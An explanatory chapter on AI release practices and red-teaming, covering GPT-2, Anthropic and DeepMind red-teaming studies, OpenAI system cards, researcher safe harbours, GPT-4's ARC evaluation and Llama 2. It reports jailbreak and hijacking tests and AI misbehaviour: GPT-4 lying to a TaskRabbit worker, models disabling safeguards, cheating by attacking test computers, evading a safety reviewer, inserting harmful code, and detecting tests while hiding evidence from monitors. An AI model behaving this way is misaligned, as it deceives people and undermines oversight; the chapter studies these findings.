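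Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated the full GPT-2 model and would release it unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, talked to him about disinformation, but Leahy still leaned towards releasing it. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that labs with safety concerns ought to be able to take their time without others rushing past them. This argument persuaded Leahy to keep his model private. The model later turned out to be much worse than GPT-2, so his decision mattered mainly as an example.

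By late 2019, Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, was crediting OpenAI with influencing how other groups released their work. Google and Microsoft both withheld large language models in early 2020. It is hard to say how much this reflected a new norm and how much it reflected fear of bad headlines, which was the OpenAI employee's explanation for NVIDIA's caution. Before releasing CTRL, Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations. The Partnership's staff gave Salesforce a list of questions about possible harms, and Salesforce kept its answers confidential.

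Practicing a precaution early can also make later warnings less believable. People often bring up GPT-2 when a developer restricts a new model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In 2024, Clark, by then at Anthropic, compared the GPT-2 decision to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

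When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private instead of releasing them in stages, and let customers use the model only through an API. Training GPT-3 took more than 100 times as much computing as training GPT-2, and other groups needed much longer to replicate it.

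## Red-teaming experiments: Anthropic's 2022 study and later programmes

After developers began keeping the weights of their largest models private, outsiders depended more on the developers for evidence of how those models behaved under attack. In 2022, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of attacks on its own models, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022). In the experiments, 324 people made 38,961 attempts to draw harmful replies from twelve models, and Anthropic released the conversations for other researchers to study.

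### How Anthropic ran the study

The testers were crowdworkers in the United States. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Anthropic asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and mostly let them choose the subject.

At each turn, the assistant gave two replies and the tester picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a separate preference model, which gives any reply a harmlessness score. The researchers did not define harm for the testers because they considered the concept too complex and subjective.

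The study compared four kinds of assistant, each in three sizes: 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Testers did not know which one they were talking to.

| Kind of assistant | How it worked | Attacks, all sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model with one example conversation to imitate | 5,152 |
| Prompted | The same model with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 |
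| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies and the preference model chose the two least harmful | 3,981 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Further training rewarded the prompted model for replies that the preference model scored highly | 7,871 |

The largest prompted model received 17,739 of the attacks because those conversations supplied the training data for the preference model.

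### Results by size and training

The researchers measured success in two ways. Testers rated each of their own attacks from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful), and by their account about 35 per cent succeeded. The second measure was the lowest harmlessness score among the assistant's replies in each conversation.

The 14 good examples made little difference on either measure. This surprised the researchers, who had previously found that the same examples reduced toxic output on a fixed set of test inputs. They suggested that the fixed inputs were less adversarial than a persistent person. Rejection sampling gave the best protection overall, but often because the assistant evaded the question, and evasive answers may be harmless without being very useful.

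Judged by harmlessness score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and the largest scored as well as the rejection-sampling model of the same size. The testers' own ratings, however, showed no clear trend with size for any kind of assistant.

RLHF had trained the models to score well with the preference model that was now grading them, which makes the improvement with size less convincing. Larger models may have become safer, or only better at getting high scores. The testers' ratings, a useful independent check, do not confirm the trend. Even the better-protected models gave some harmful replies.

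Human raters also often disagreed. Ganguli and colleagues took 1,000 of the conversations and had three other people rate each one. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.32 among the three reviewers and the original tester. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original tester. They called this "poor to fair" agreement. A success rate of 35 per cent therefore depends partly on who is judging, and a small difference between two models could come from the raters.

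The attacks were also less varied than one might expect from their number. About 50 people produced 80 per cent of them. Some used templates to make many similar attacks quickly, which made sense for workers paid by the task. Nobody tested whether the models would write harmful code, although their training data included code. Some testers asked about weapons or drugs, but the researchers did not know whether those testers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the released data.

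### Using one model to attack another

Paying people to write attacks is slow and expensive. A few months before Anthropic's study, researchers at Google's DeepMind tried using a language model instead (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*). One model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive.

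In the simplest version, the attacking model wrote half a million questions without any training for the task. The classifier marked 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to provoke offensive answers. Its success rate rose above 40 per cent, but it kept exploiting the same weakness, and 78 per cent of its questions now contained the same word.

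A developer who wants to know how many different things can go wrong needs varied questions, even if most of them fail to elicit a bad answer. The trained attacker is better for learning how badly a model can do against someone who has found a weak point. Perez and colleagues used several methods because none was best for both purposes.

Automated questions also exposed different faults from human ones. In an earlier collection of questions that people had written to provoke chatbots, 36 per cent were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 per cent of the half million automated ones. The automated questions could therefore show the chatbot responding offensively to innocent questions. In other automated tests, it repeated private training data and gave out real people's phone numbers as its own.

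The main weakness is the classifier. One that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless answers would produce nearly 5,000 false alarms in half a million tests. Missed offences are worse, because people can check flagged answers by hand but are unlikely to find errors among the rest. Automation also does not settle what counts as harmful, because classifiers learn from human labels, and Ganguli and colleagues found that people often disagree on those labels.

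### How a red-teaming programme runs

Large developers now combine human and automated attacks, and repeat them as they change the model and its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is a good example. It covers a family of three models released in July, of which GPT-5.6 Sol was the most capable.

A programme begins with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI, what they want to do and what currently stops them. In cybersecurity, OpenAI was most concerned about attacks on industrial control systems, software flaws that would let an attack spread by itself, and multibillion-dollar break-ins at banks. It expected an attacker to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model to do any of these, so it focused more on universal jailbreaks than on inputs that worked for only one request.

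The developer then chooses testers who suit those threats. Crowdworkers with half an hour each tend to try whatever is easiest to provoke, while specialists can spend months on a difficult risk, as some did for GPT-4. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used its own staff, automated search, four private firms and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The automated search used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one A100, an older AI chip, or about 29 days on 1,000 of them.

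Testers also need access to the system. OpenAI gave the outside firms a connection that behaved like the public product but also showed them how its classifiers labelled each message and the reasoning of its safety monitor. Ordinary attackers do not see this information, which helps testers find weak points faster. If a team fails to get past the safeguards even with this information, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than if the team had used only the public app.

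OpenAI then measured whether the jailbroken model could still complete difficult work, since a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards but impairs the model's abilities is not much use to a criminal. It tried the best jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 per cent of the tasks.

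OpenAI then repaired the safeguards and retested them, and the same attack succeeded on none of the tasks. The repair worked against that attack, but retesting a known jailbreak cannot show how the system will handle a new one.

UK AISI reported jailbreaks to OpenAI over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response. In every round before the launch, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks reported by launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI released the models anyway, arguing that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and that the aim is to make them hard to find and use. It also relied on account bans and on continued testing after release.

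Later programmes can test for faults that earlier ones found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes regression tests, which try old attacks on a new system to check that old faults have not returned. OpenAI found no material regressions. Searches for new methods found jailbreaks that got help with developing cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

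OpenAI estimated that one part of the automated testing for Astra took 200,000 A100 hours. The figure covers only that part and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, so it does not show that OpenAI tested Astra less than GPT-5.6. OpenAI also said that its newer attackers found more for the same amount of computing. Hours of computing are a poor measure of how thorough a search was, even when a developer counts them in the same way.

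Comparisons between models need similar care. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent for Astra on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from programs that OpenAI had told to beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. But half the attacks came from a program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

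### What a clean result proves

If a red team makes 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, it can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above about 0.3 per cent. For any large number *n* of independent failed attempts, this upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, a million attempts would still produce about 3,000 successes.

The calculation assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from the kinds of attack the model will face. Red teams often break this assumption by trying similar attacks. If the 1,000 attempts were 50 ideas, each tried in 20 versions that succeed or fail together, the team would have only 50 independent results, and the upper bound would be about 6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. The templates in Anthropic's study and the repeated word in DeepMind's are examples of this overlap.

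Real attackers violate the assumption in a more dangerous way, because they learn from each refusal, change their approach and tell others what works. After one person finds a universal jailbreak, the next thousand attempts may nearly all succeed. Over a million attempts, successes could therefore stay close to zero for months and then rise very quickly, which an average rate of 0.3 per cent would not show.

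Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success even if the attacker learns nothing from them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried to hijack Astra through outside material that Astra handled while working. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, down from 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, those figures would correspond to about 0.6 and 2.1 per cent per attempt. A developer could truthfully publish either pair of numbers, so readers need to know how many attempts the attacker had.

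Perez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a clean result was evidence of low risk only for the kinds of input that the test covered. OpenAI tested whether Astra would cheat on very hard problems by attacking the computers running the test. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest effort. OpenAI also warns that Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks, since the test involved only two planted targets.

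### Whether red-teaming is security theatre

By late 2023, governments were also relying on red-teaming. A US executive order on AI mentioned it eight times. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether this reliance was justified. They examined six exercises, including the Anthropic and DeepMind experiments, and 104 research papers. They concluded that treating red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern came close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

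They complained, in part, that exercises differed in their goals, testers and criteria for success. The papers also focused mostly on outputs that people disagree about, such as hate speech. Sixty-nine of the 104 dealt only with risks of this kind, while 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would reject, such as revealing private information.

All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision against releasing the model. Companies published examples from only three of the exercises and did not give the full cost of any. Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether a developer had fixed the faults. They feared that red-teaming could become a stamp of approval, especially because an internal team may be reluctant to recommend stopping a release and an outside team usually has no power to stop one.

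The lack of any cancelled release is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a developer that has fixed the faults it found may have good reason to go ahead. The missing information about repairs is a more serious problem, because without it outsiders cannot tell whether the developer had such a reason. Feffer and colleagues also acknowledged that companies may do more in private, and that in every exercise red-teaming had found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to miss. They wanted developers to use red-teaming alongside audits and other evaluations.

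They proposed that every report should at least state the resources used, how well the exercise met goals set beforehand, the repairs, and any other evaluations of the system. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 includes some of this information. It gives the computing time, the effect of one repair and UK AISI's unflattering results. It does not give the cost in money or the number of human testers, and it says little about what the repairs were. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, since details of a defence can help attackers get round it, but the cost of a test would be of little use to them.

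In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team responded to the scepticism. Drawing on tests of more than 100 of the company's products, it argued that red teams should imitate real attacks on whole products instead of testing only the underlying model. Later that year, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticised current practice for still focusing too narrowly on technical faults in models, despite decades of experience in cybersecurity. The two papers largely agree about what red teams should do but give different impressions of how much progress the industry has made.

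### Protecting outside testers

OpenAI permits the firms it hires to attack its models, but a university researcher who does so uninvited may be breaking its terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, after he showed that its images could closely copy existing work. Replacing the accounts cost him hundreds of dollars.

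Researchers also feared lawsuits under US laws against hacking and breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues thought this fear affected which models people studied. Much of the research used Meta's Llama models, partly because a researcher who runs a downloaded model has no account to lose.

Their evidence came mainly from their own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, which they admitted was an imperfect sample. It left out people who had been too worried to start. More than 350 AI researchers and professionals shared their concern and signed an open letter about the legal risks, according to the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024).

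Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Several companies already gave legal protection to people who tested ordinary computer security, but most did not extend it to research on harmful outputs. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

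Criminals could call themselves researchers, but Longpre and colleagues' proposal handles this well for lawsuits. Legal protection would depend on what people did, including reporting faults promptly and usually keeping them secret for 90 days. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit a crime would get no protection.

Decisions about accounts are harder, because a company may have to decide whether to block someone before it knows what they intend. The researchers suggested that universities and non-profits could vet applicants and take responsibility for any misuse. Companies unwilling to share this decision could instead offer a transparent appeals process.

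After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety, though the limits remained unclear. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the case for a safe harbour to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

The government's response was mixed. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks, allows temporary exemptions that officials review every three years. In October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported, the Copyright Office rejected one for research on the trustworthiness of AI. NTIA had supported an exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, thought that the researchers' difficulties came from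 companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201. An exemption would not, for example, force a company to reopen a suspended account.

The Copyright Office said that common methods of AI research do not violate Section 1201 (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*), which removed some of the uncertainty. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that other methods could still be illegal under Section 1201 or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

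In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to report security flaws, introduced a standard promise that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith research on their AI systems. CyberScoop reported that the promise builds on a 2022 Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. The promise is voluntary, so it does not cover researchers who test the systems of a company that has not adopted it.

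## GPT-4 in 2023: a closed model with a system card

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 through ChatGPT and an API. As with GPT-3, it kept the weights private, but this time it also kept secret nearly everything about how it had built the model. It did publish a system card of about 60 pages on the model's risks.

### What OpenAI published and withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) only outlines how the company made the model. GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word, using public data, such as web pages, and licensed data, then fine-tuned it with RLHF. The company did not disclose the model's size or other details of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, how it put the dataset together or how it ran the training. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale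 models", without explaining how much each reason counted.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 had given the Brown students enough detail to build an equivalent model, but the GPT-4 report gave its readers much less.

The report gives far more detail about results. GPT-4 scored in the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10 per cent. OpenAI also showed that it could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models trained in the same way. It fitted their results to the curve *L*(*C*) = *aCᵇ* + *c*, where *C* is the computing used in training, *L* is the model's error in predicting text, and *c* is the error that would remain with unlimited computing. The curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately, although none of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. The chart gives computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so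 readers can see that the method worked without learning how much computing GPT-4 used.

### Twelve risks and fifty experts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* covers twelve areas of risk.

| Risk area | One of the findings |
|---|---|
| Made-up facts | GPT-4 still invented facts, but scored 19 percentage points better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false claims about the world |
| Harmful content | An early version gave advice on self-harm and on planning violence |
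| Bias | The launched version still reinforced stereotypes |
| Disinformation | GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor |
| Weapons | It sometimes saved hours of research, but long answers were often vague or wrong |
| Privacy | It could help identify people when combined with outside data |
| Cybersecurity | It could explain some software flaws and draft phishing emails, but was poor at building attacks |
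| Risky emergent behaviour | Early versions failed at copying themselves and gathering resources |
| Interactions with other systems | With added tools, it found substitutes for a chemical that a tester could buy |
| Economic impacts | It might automate some jobs, including ones that need years of experience |
| Acceleration | Forecasters expected a longer delay before release to reduce racing between developers |
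| Overreliance | Users may stop checking a model that is usually right |

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and engaged more than 50 in total. They worked in fairness, AI alignment, online trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and health care. Many could judge whether a dangerous answer would work, which Anthropic's crowdworkers often could not. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choice of experts probably favoured risks that universities and AI companies already worried about.

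The testers assessing weapons risks asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions. This comparison comes closer than a count of bad answers to measuring marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people can already do. But it was not a controlled trial, and OpenAI did not report how many questions the testers asked.

In the chemistry test, an expert connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a planner for chemical synthesis and a tool that checked suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds for sale. The expert ordered one, and the supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the expert's home for reasons OpenAI could not determine.

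OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might affect competition between AI developers. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would ease the pressure to race. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly to ease this pressure. It published the forecast but released the model without the further delay.

### The early model and the launched one

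OpenAI compared GPT-4-early, which it had trained to follow instructions but given very few protections, with GPT-4-launch, the version for the public. In one example, the early version named websites that sold unlicensed guns, and the launched version refused. In another, both versions wrote a program that rated people's attractiveness by race and gender when asked, and the launched version only added a warning that the subject was controversial.

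OpenAI said it had picked the examples by hand, so they do not show how often either version misbehaved. The company's main measurements compare GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely to answer requests that OpenAI's rules disallowed, and it followed the company's policies 29 per cent more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. On a public test of toxic language, 0.73 per cent of GPT-4's outputs were toxic, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

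The 82 per cent figure is a relative reduction, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 40 out of 100 disallowed requests, GPT-4 would still have answered about 7. The figure also mixes the effect of the safety work with every other difference between the two models. Running the same requests through GPT-4-early would have isolated the safety work better, but OpenAI published no such figure.

Some of the published results were unflattering, including jailbreaks that worked on the launched model. OpenAI also found that the later training had made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. On a set of exam questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual success rate rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

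### The Alignment Research Center's test

OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent testing organisation METR. OpenAI asked ARC to test whether the model could survive and spread without human help, by acquiring resources and copying itself.

According to OpenAI, ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this system, given a rented cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

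In one of these tasks, which became famous, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was one. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The lie was only one step in a much longer job, and overall ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

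ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. Both differences were relevant to the earlier versions' failures. OpenAI wrote that no one could reliably judge the launched model until ARC had tested it and done its own fine-tuning.

METR (2024) later showed how much tests of an early version can understate a model's abilities. It tested agents built on several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 raised the agents' success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's improvements to prompts, tools and computing added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

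For judging the launch, ARC's not having tested the final version was probably a more serious gap than its not having fine-tuned the model, because ordinary customers would not be fine-tuning GPT-4 at that stage. Fine-tuning would have mattered more if someone had stolen the weights. Both gaps made ARC more likely to miss an ability, so its negative result was reassuring mainly about the weaker models it had tested.

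ARC's team continued the work after GPT-4's launch. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) named the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and argued that measuring it could help developers decide how much security and monitoring a model needs.

### The case for keeping GPT-4 closed

Jailbreaks still worked on GPT-4 after safety training, and OpenAI concluded that it also needed to monitor for abuse and be able to improve the model quickly. It could do both because it kept the weights private.

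OpenAI used classifiers and human reviewers to find misuse. It warned, suspended or banned users who repeatedly broke the rules, and investigated unusual traffic for new kinds of abuse. It also used data from the service to train the model. Most of the requests it used to teach GPT-4 when to refuse came from users, with their consent, and it used ChatGPT answers that people had flagged as false to train GPT-4 not to make up facts. If OpenAI had published the weights, it would have lost much of this information and the ability to withdraw the model.

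These are good reasons to keep the weights private, but they do not explain why OpenAI also kept the model's size secret. Knowing the number of parameters would hardly help anyone get past a filter. The safety argument for secrecy about training must be that details help other groups build similar models sooner, perhaps with less care. The replication of GPT-2 somewhat supports this argument. But secrecy also protects OpenAI from competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

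Safety and competitive motives still overlap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's outputs, as a risk to safety and national security. The company described measures to protect its models' exact reasoning and to detect and disrupt organised copying. These measures would also make it harder for rivals to catch up.

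### What outsiders could check

The main objection to OpenAI's secrecy is that other researchers could not reproduce GPT-4 or verify much of what the company wrote about it. They could query the launched model and measure its answers, but had no way to repeat the comparison with GPT-4-early or examine the training data.

The training data matter because a model may do well on a test only by having seen the questions in training. OpenAI checked for this itself and found that part of BIG-bench, a well-known collection of tests, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. That was honest, but readers had to trust that OpenAI had found every such case.

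OpenAI replied to this concern in the report itself, saying it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It also released Evals, its software for building and running tests, so that others could look for faults in its models.

Public testing found faults in GPT-4. A later revision of the card credits Shane Jones, a software engineer, with publicly identifying an inconsistency in the model's refusals. But testing a model hosted by its developer reveals little about how the developer trained it. Giving chosen advisers private access lets the developer decide who checks its claims and how much they see. In ARC's earlier work, for example, OpenAI set the limits that weakened ARC's conclusion.

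### Later cards: more testing, less about training

OpenAI now routinely publishes system cards. The card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is about 40 per cent longer than the GPT-4 card and keeps several of its features, including attacks by experts, comparisons with an earlier model and frank statements about the limits of the tests.

| | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
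| Length | About 175,000 characters | About 248,000 characters |
| Sources of training data | Public and licensed data | "Diverse datasets" |
| Formal risk level | None | "Critical" for cybersecurity, under OpenAI's own framework |
| Outside tests of autonomy or deception | ARC, on earlier versions | UK AISI, and Apollo Research on a near-final version |
| Use inside OpenAI | Not covered | Encryption, monitoring and a period of restricted use |
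| Chapter or section of its own | Economic impacts; racing between developers | Whether monitors can detect misbehaviour |

Models now carry out long tasks by themselves, and the new tests reflect this. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions, such as disabling a safeguard without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

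UK AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity problems in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the task, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days to test Astra. It found frequent references to being tested in Astra's written reasoning, including in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. OpenAI published the outside testers' doubts as well as their results, as it had with ARC in 2023. It also reported that Astra's reasoning gave monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' had.

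System cards have continued to grow since Astra. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, biological capabilities alone take up pages 7 to 22, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The GPT-4 card gave about two pages to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons together. Longer cards can still have large gaps. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's card, Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's cards leave out many things that Anthropic's include.

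OpenAI has disclosed less about training over time, though the decline has not been steady. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) named three sources of data: the public internet, outside partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. That was slightly more than the company had disclosed for GPT-4. The Astra card named no sources, and its whole section on data and training takes up about a page.

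Commercial interest probably explains much of this difference. A developer can publish test results to reassure customers and governments without showing rivals how to build the model, but publishing details about data and training methods would help rivals build it.

Readers need to know something about a model's training to interpret its test results. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a block by an automatic safety reviewer in 5 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI says it built this evaluation after Astra's training finished. If so, Astra cannot have learned to pass the test, and the result is much better evidence of how it would behave in new situations. Only someone with access to OpenAI's training records could confirm OpenAI's claim.

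## Llama 2 in 2023: open weights with testing, a licence and a model card

Meta gave outsiders much more access to its models in 2023 than OpenAI did. In February, the month before GPT-4 came out, it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers. Someone leaked them within days. In July, Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, with a licence, a model card and a long account of its safety testing.

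### The LLaMA leak

Meta said it wanted researchers to study problems such as bias and false information in LLaMA, so it let approved applicants download the model's files. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, the files appeared on the forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests. They spread through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass files directly to one another, so Meta had no central copy to take down.

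The risk of a leak from a gated download grows with the number of recipients. If each of 1,000 researchers had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With four recipients, the number of outside groups that got early versions of GPT-2, the chance would be about 0.4 per cent.

In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior members of a US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak predictable and complained that Meta seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk, and that LLaMA's model card and paper gave little detail compared with OpenAI's documents for ChatGPT and GPT-4. When asked to write a note posing as someone's son to get money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it.

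That difference was unsurprising, since LLaMA was a plain text predictor without the fine-tuning that teaches a chatbot to refuse. Meta had prepared it for a small group of experts and then lost control of who could use it. The senators could point only to mild misuse, such as people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder, though just three months had passed. The lesson for developers is to test a gated download as if it were going to be public.

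### What Meta released in July 2023

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta released each size in a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version, fine-tuned to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter model but held it back because the red team had not had enough time to test it.

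Meta chose not to filter toxic material out of the training data. It argued that a model trained on hate speech could be better at detecting it, and that filters can accidentally remove text about some groups of people. On a standard test, 24.6 per cent of the largest base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01 per cent for the chat version. Nearly all the protection against toxic output therefore came from fine-tuning, which users can undo. Meta warned developers not to use the base models in products without first doing significant safety training.

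Most people and companies could use Llama 2 free of charge, including commercially. But OpenSource Connections pointed out in *Is Llama 2 open source?* (2023) that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and that nobody could use the model's outputs to improve another language model. A separate acceptable-use policy banned illegal uses and some others.

In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative asked Meta to stop calling Llama 2 open source. The Initiative's definition of open source software forbids licences that discriminate against groups of people or fields of work. The 700-million-user clause broke the rule on groups, and the acceptable-use policy broke the rule on fields of work.

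The Initiative objected only to Meta's use of the name "open source", not to its wish to restrict competitors. It cited the Linux operating system, which ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets because its licence let anyone try. Meta's policy excluded uses involving controlled substances and critical infrastructure, though some of those uses could be very beneficial. Even a rule to obey the law causes problems when countries' laws conflict or a law is unjust. The Initiative later reached the same conclusion about the next generation of models in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

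The model card is a short table at the end of the Llama 2 paper. It uses several of the headings that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed, including intended uses, training data and ethical considerations. The card lists commercial and research work in English as the intended use and all other languages as out of scope. It refers readers to the body of the paper for test results. Meta also warns in the card that its tests could not cover every situation, and asks developers to test their own applications before launching them.

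That request matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because other companies will run most of the products built on it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) found no settled norms about which safety work belongs to the developer of an open model and which to its users. It recommended that developers state both what they have done and what they are leaving to others. Meta's card does some of this, and a separate guide to responsible use goes further.

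### Red-teaming and false refusals

More than 350 people red-teamed the Llama 2 models during development. They were employees, contract workers and staff from outside firms, and included experts in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, civil rights and creative writing. They worked in rounds over several months. After each round, Meta used their conversations to improve the model, and testers red-teamed the new version in the next round.

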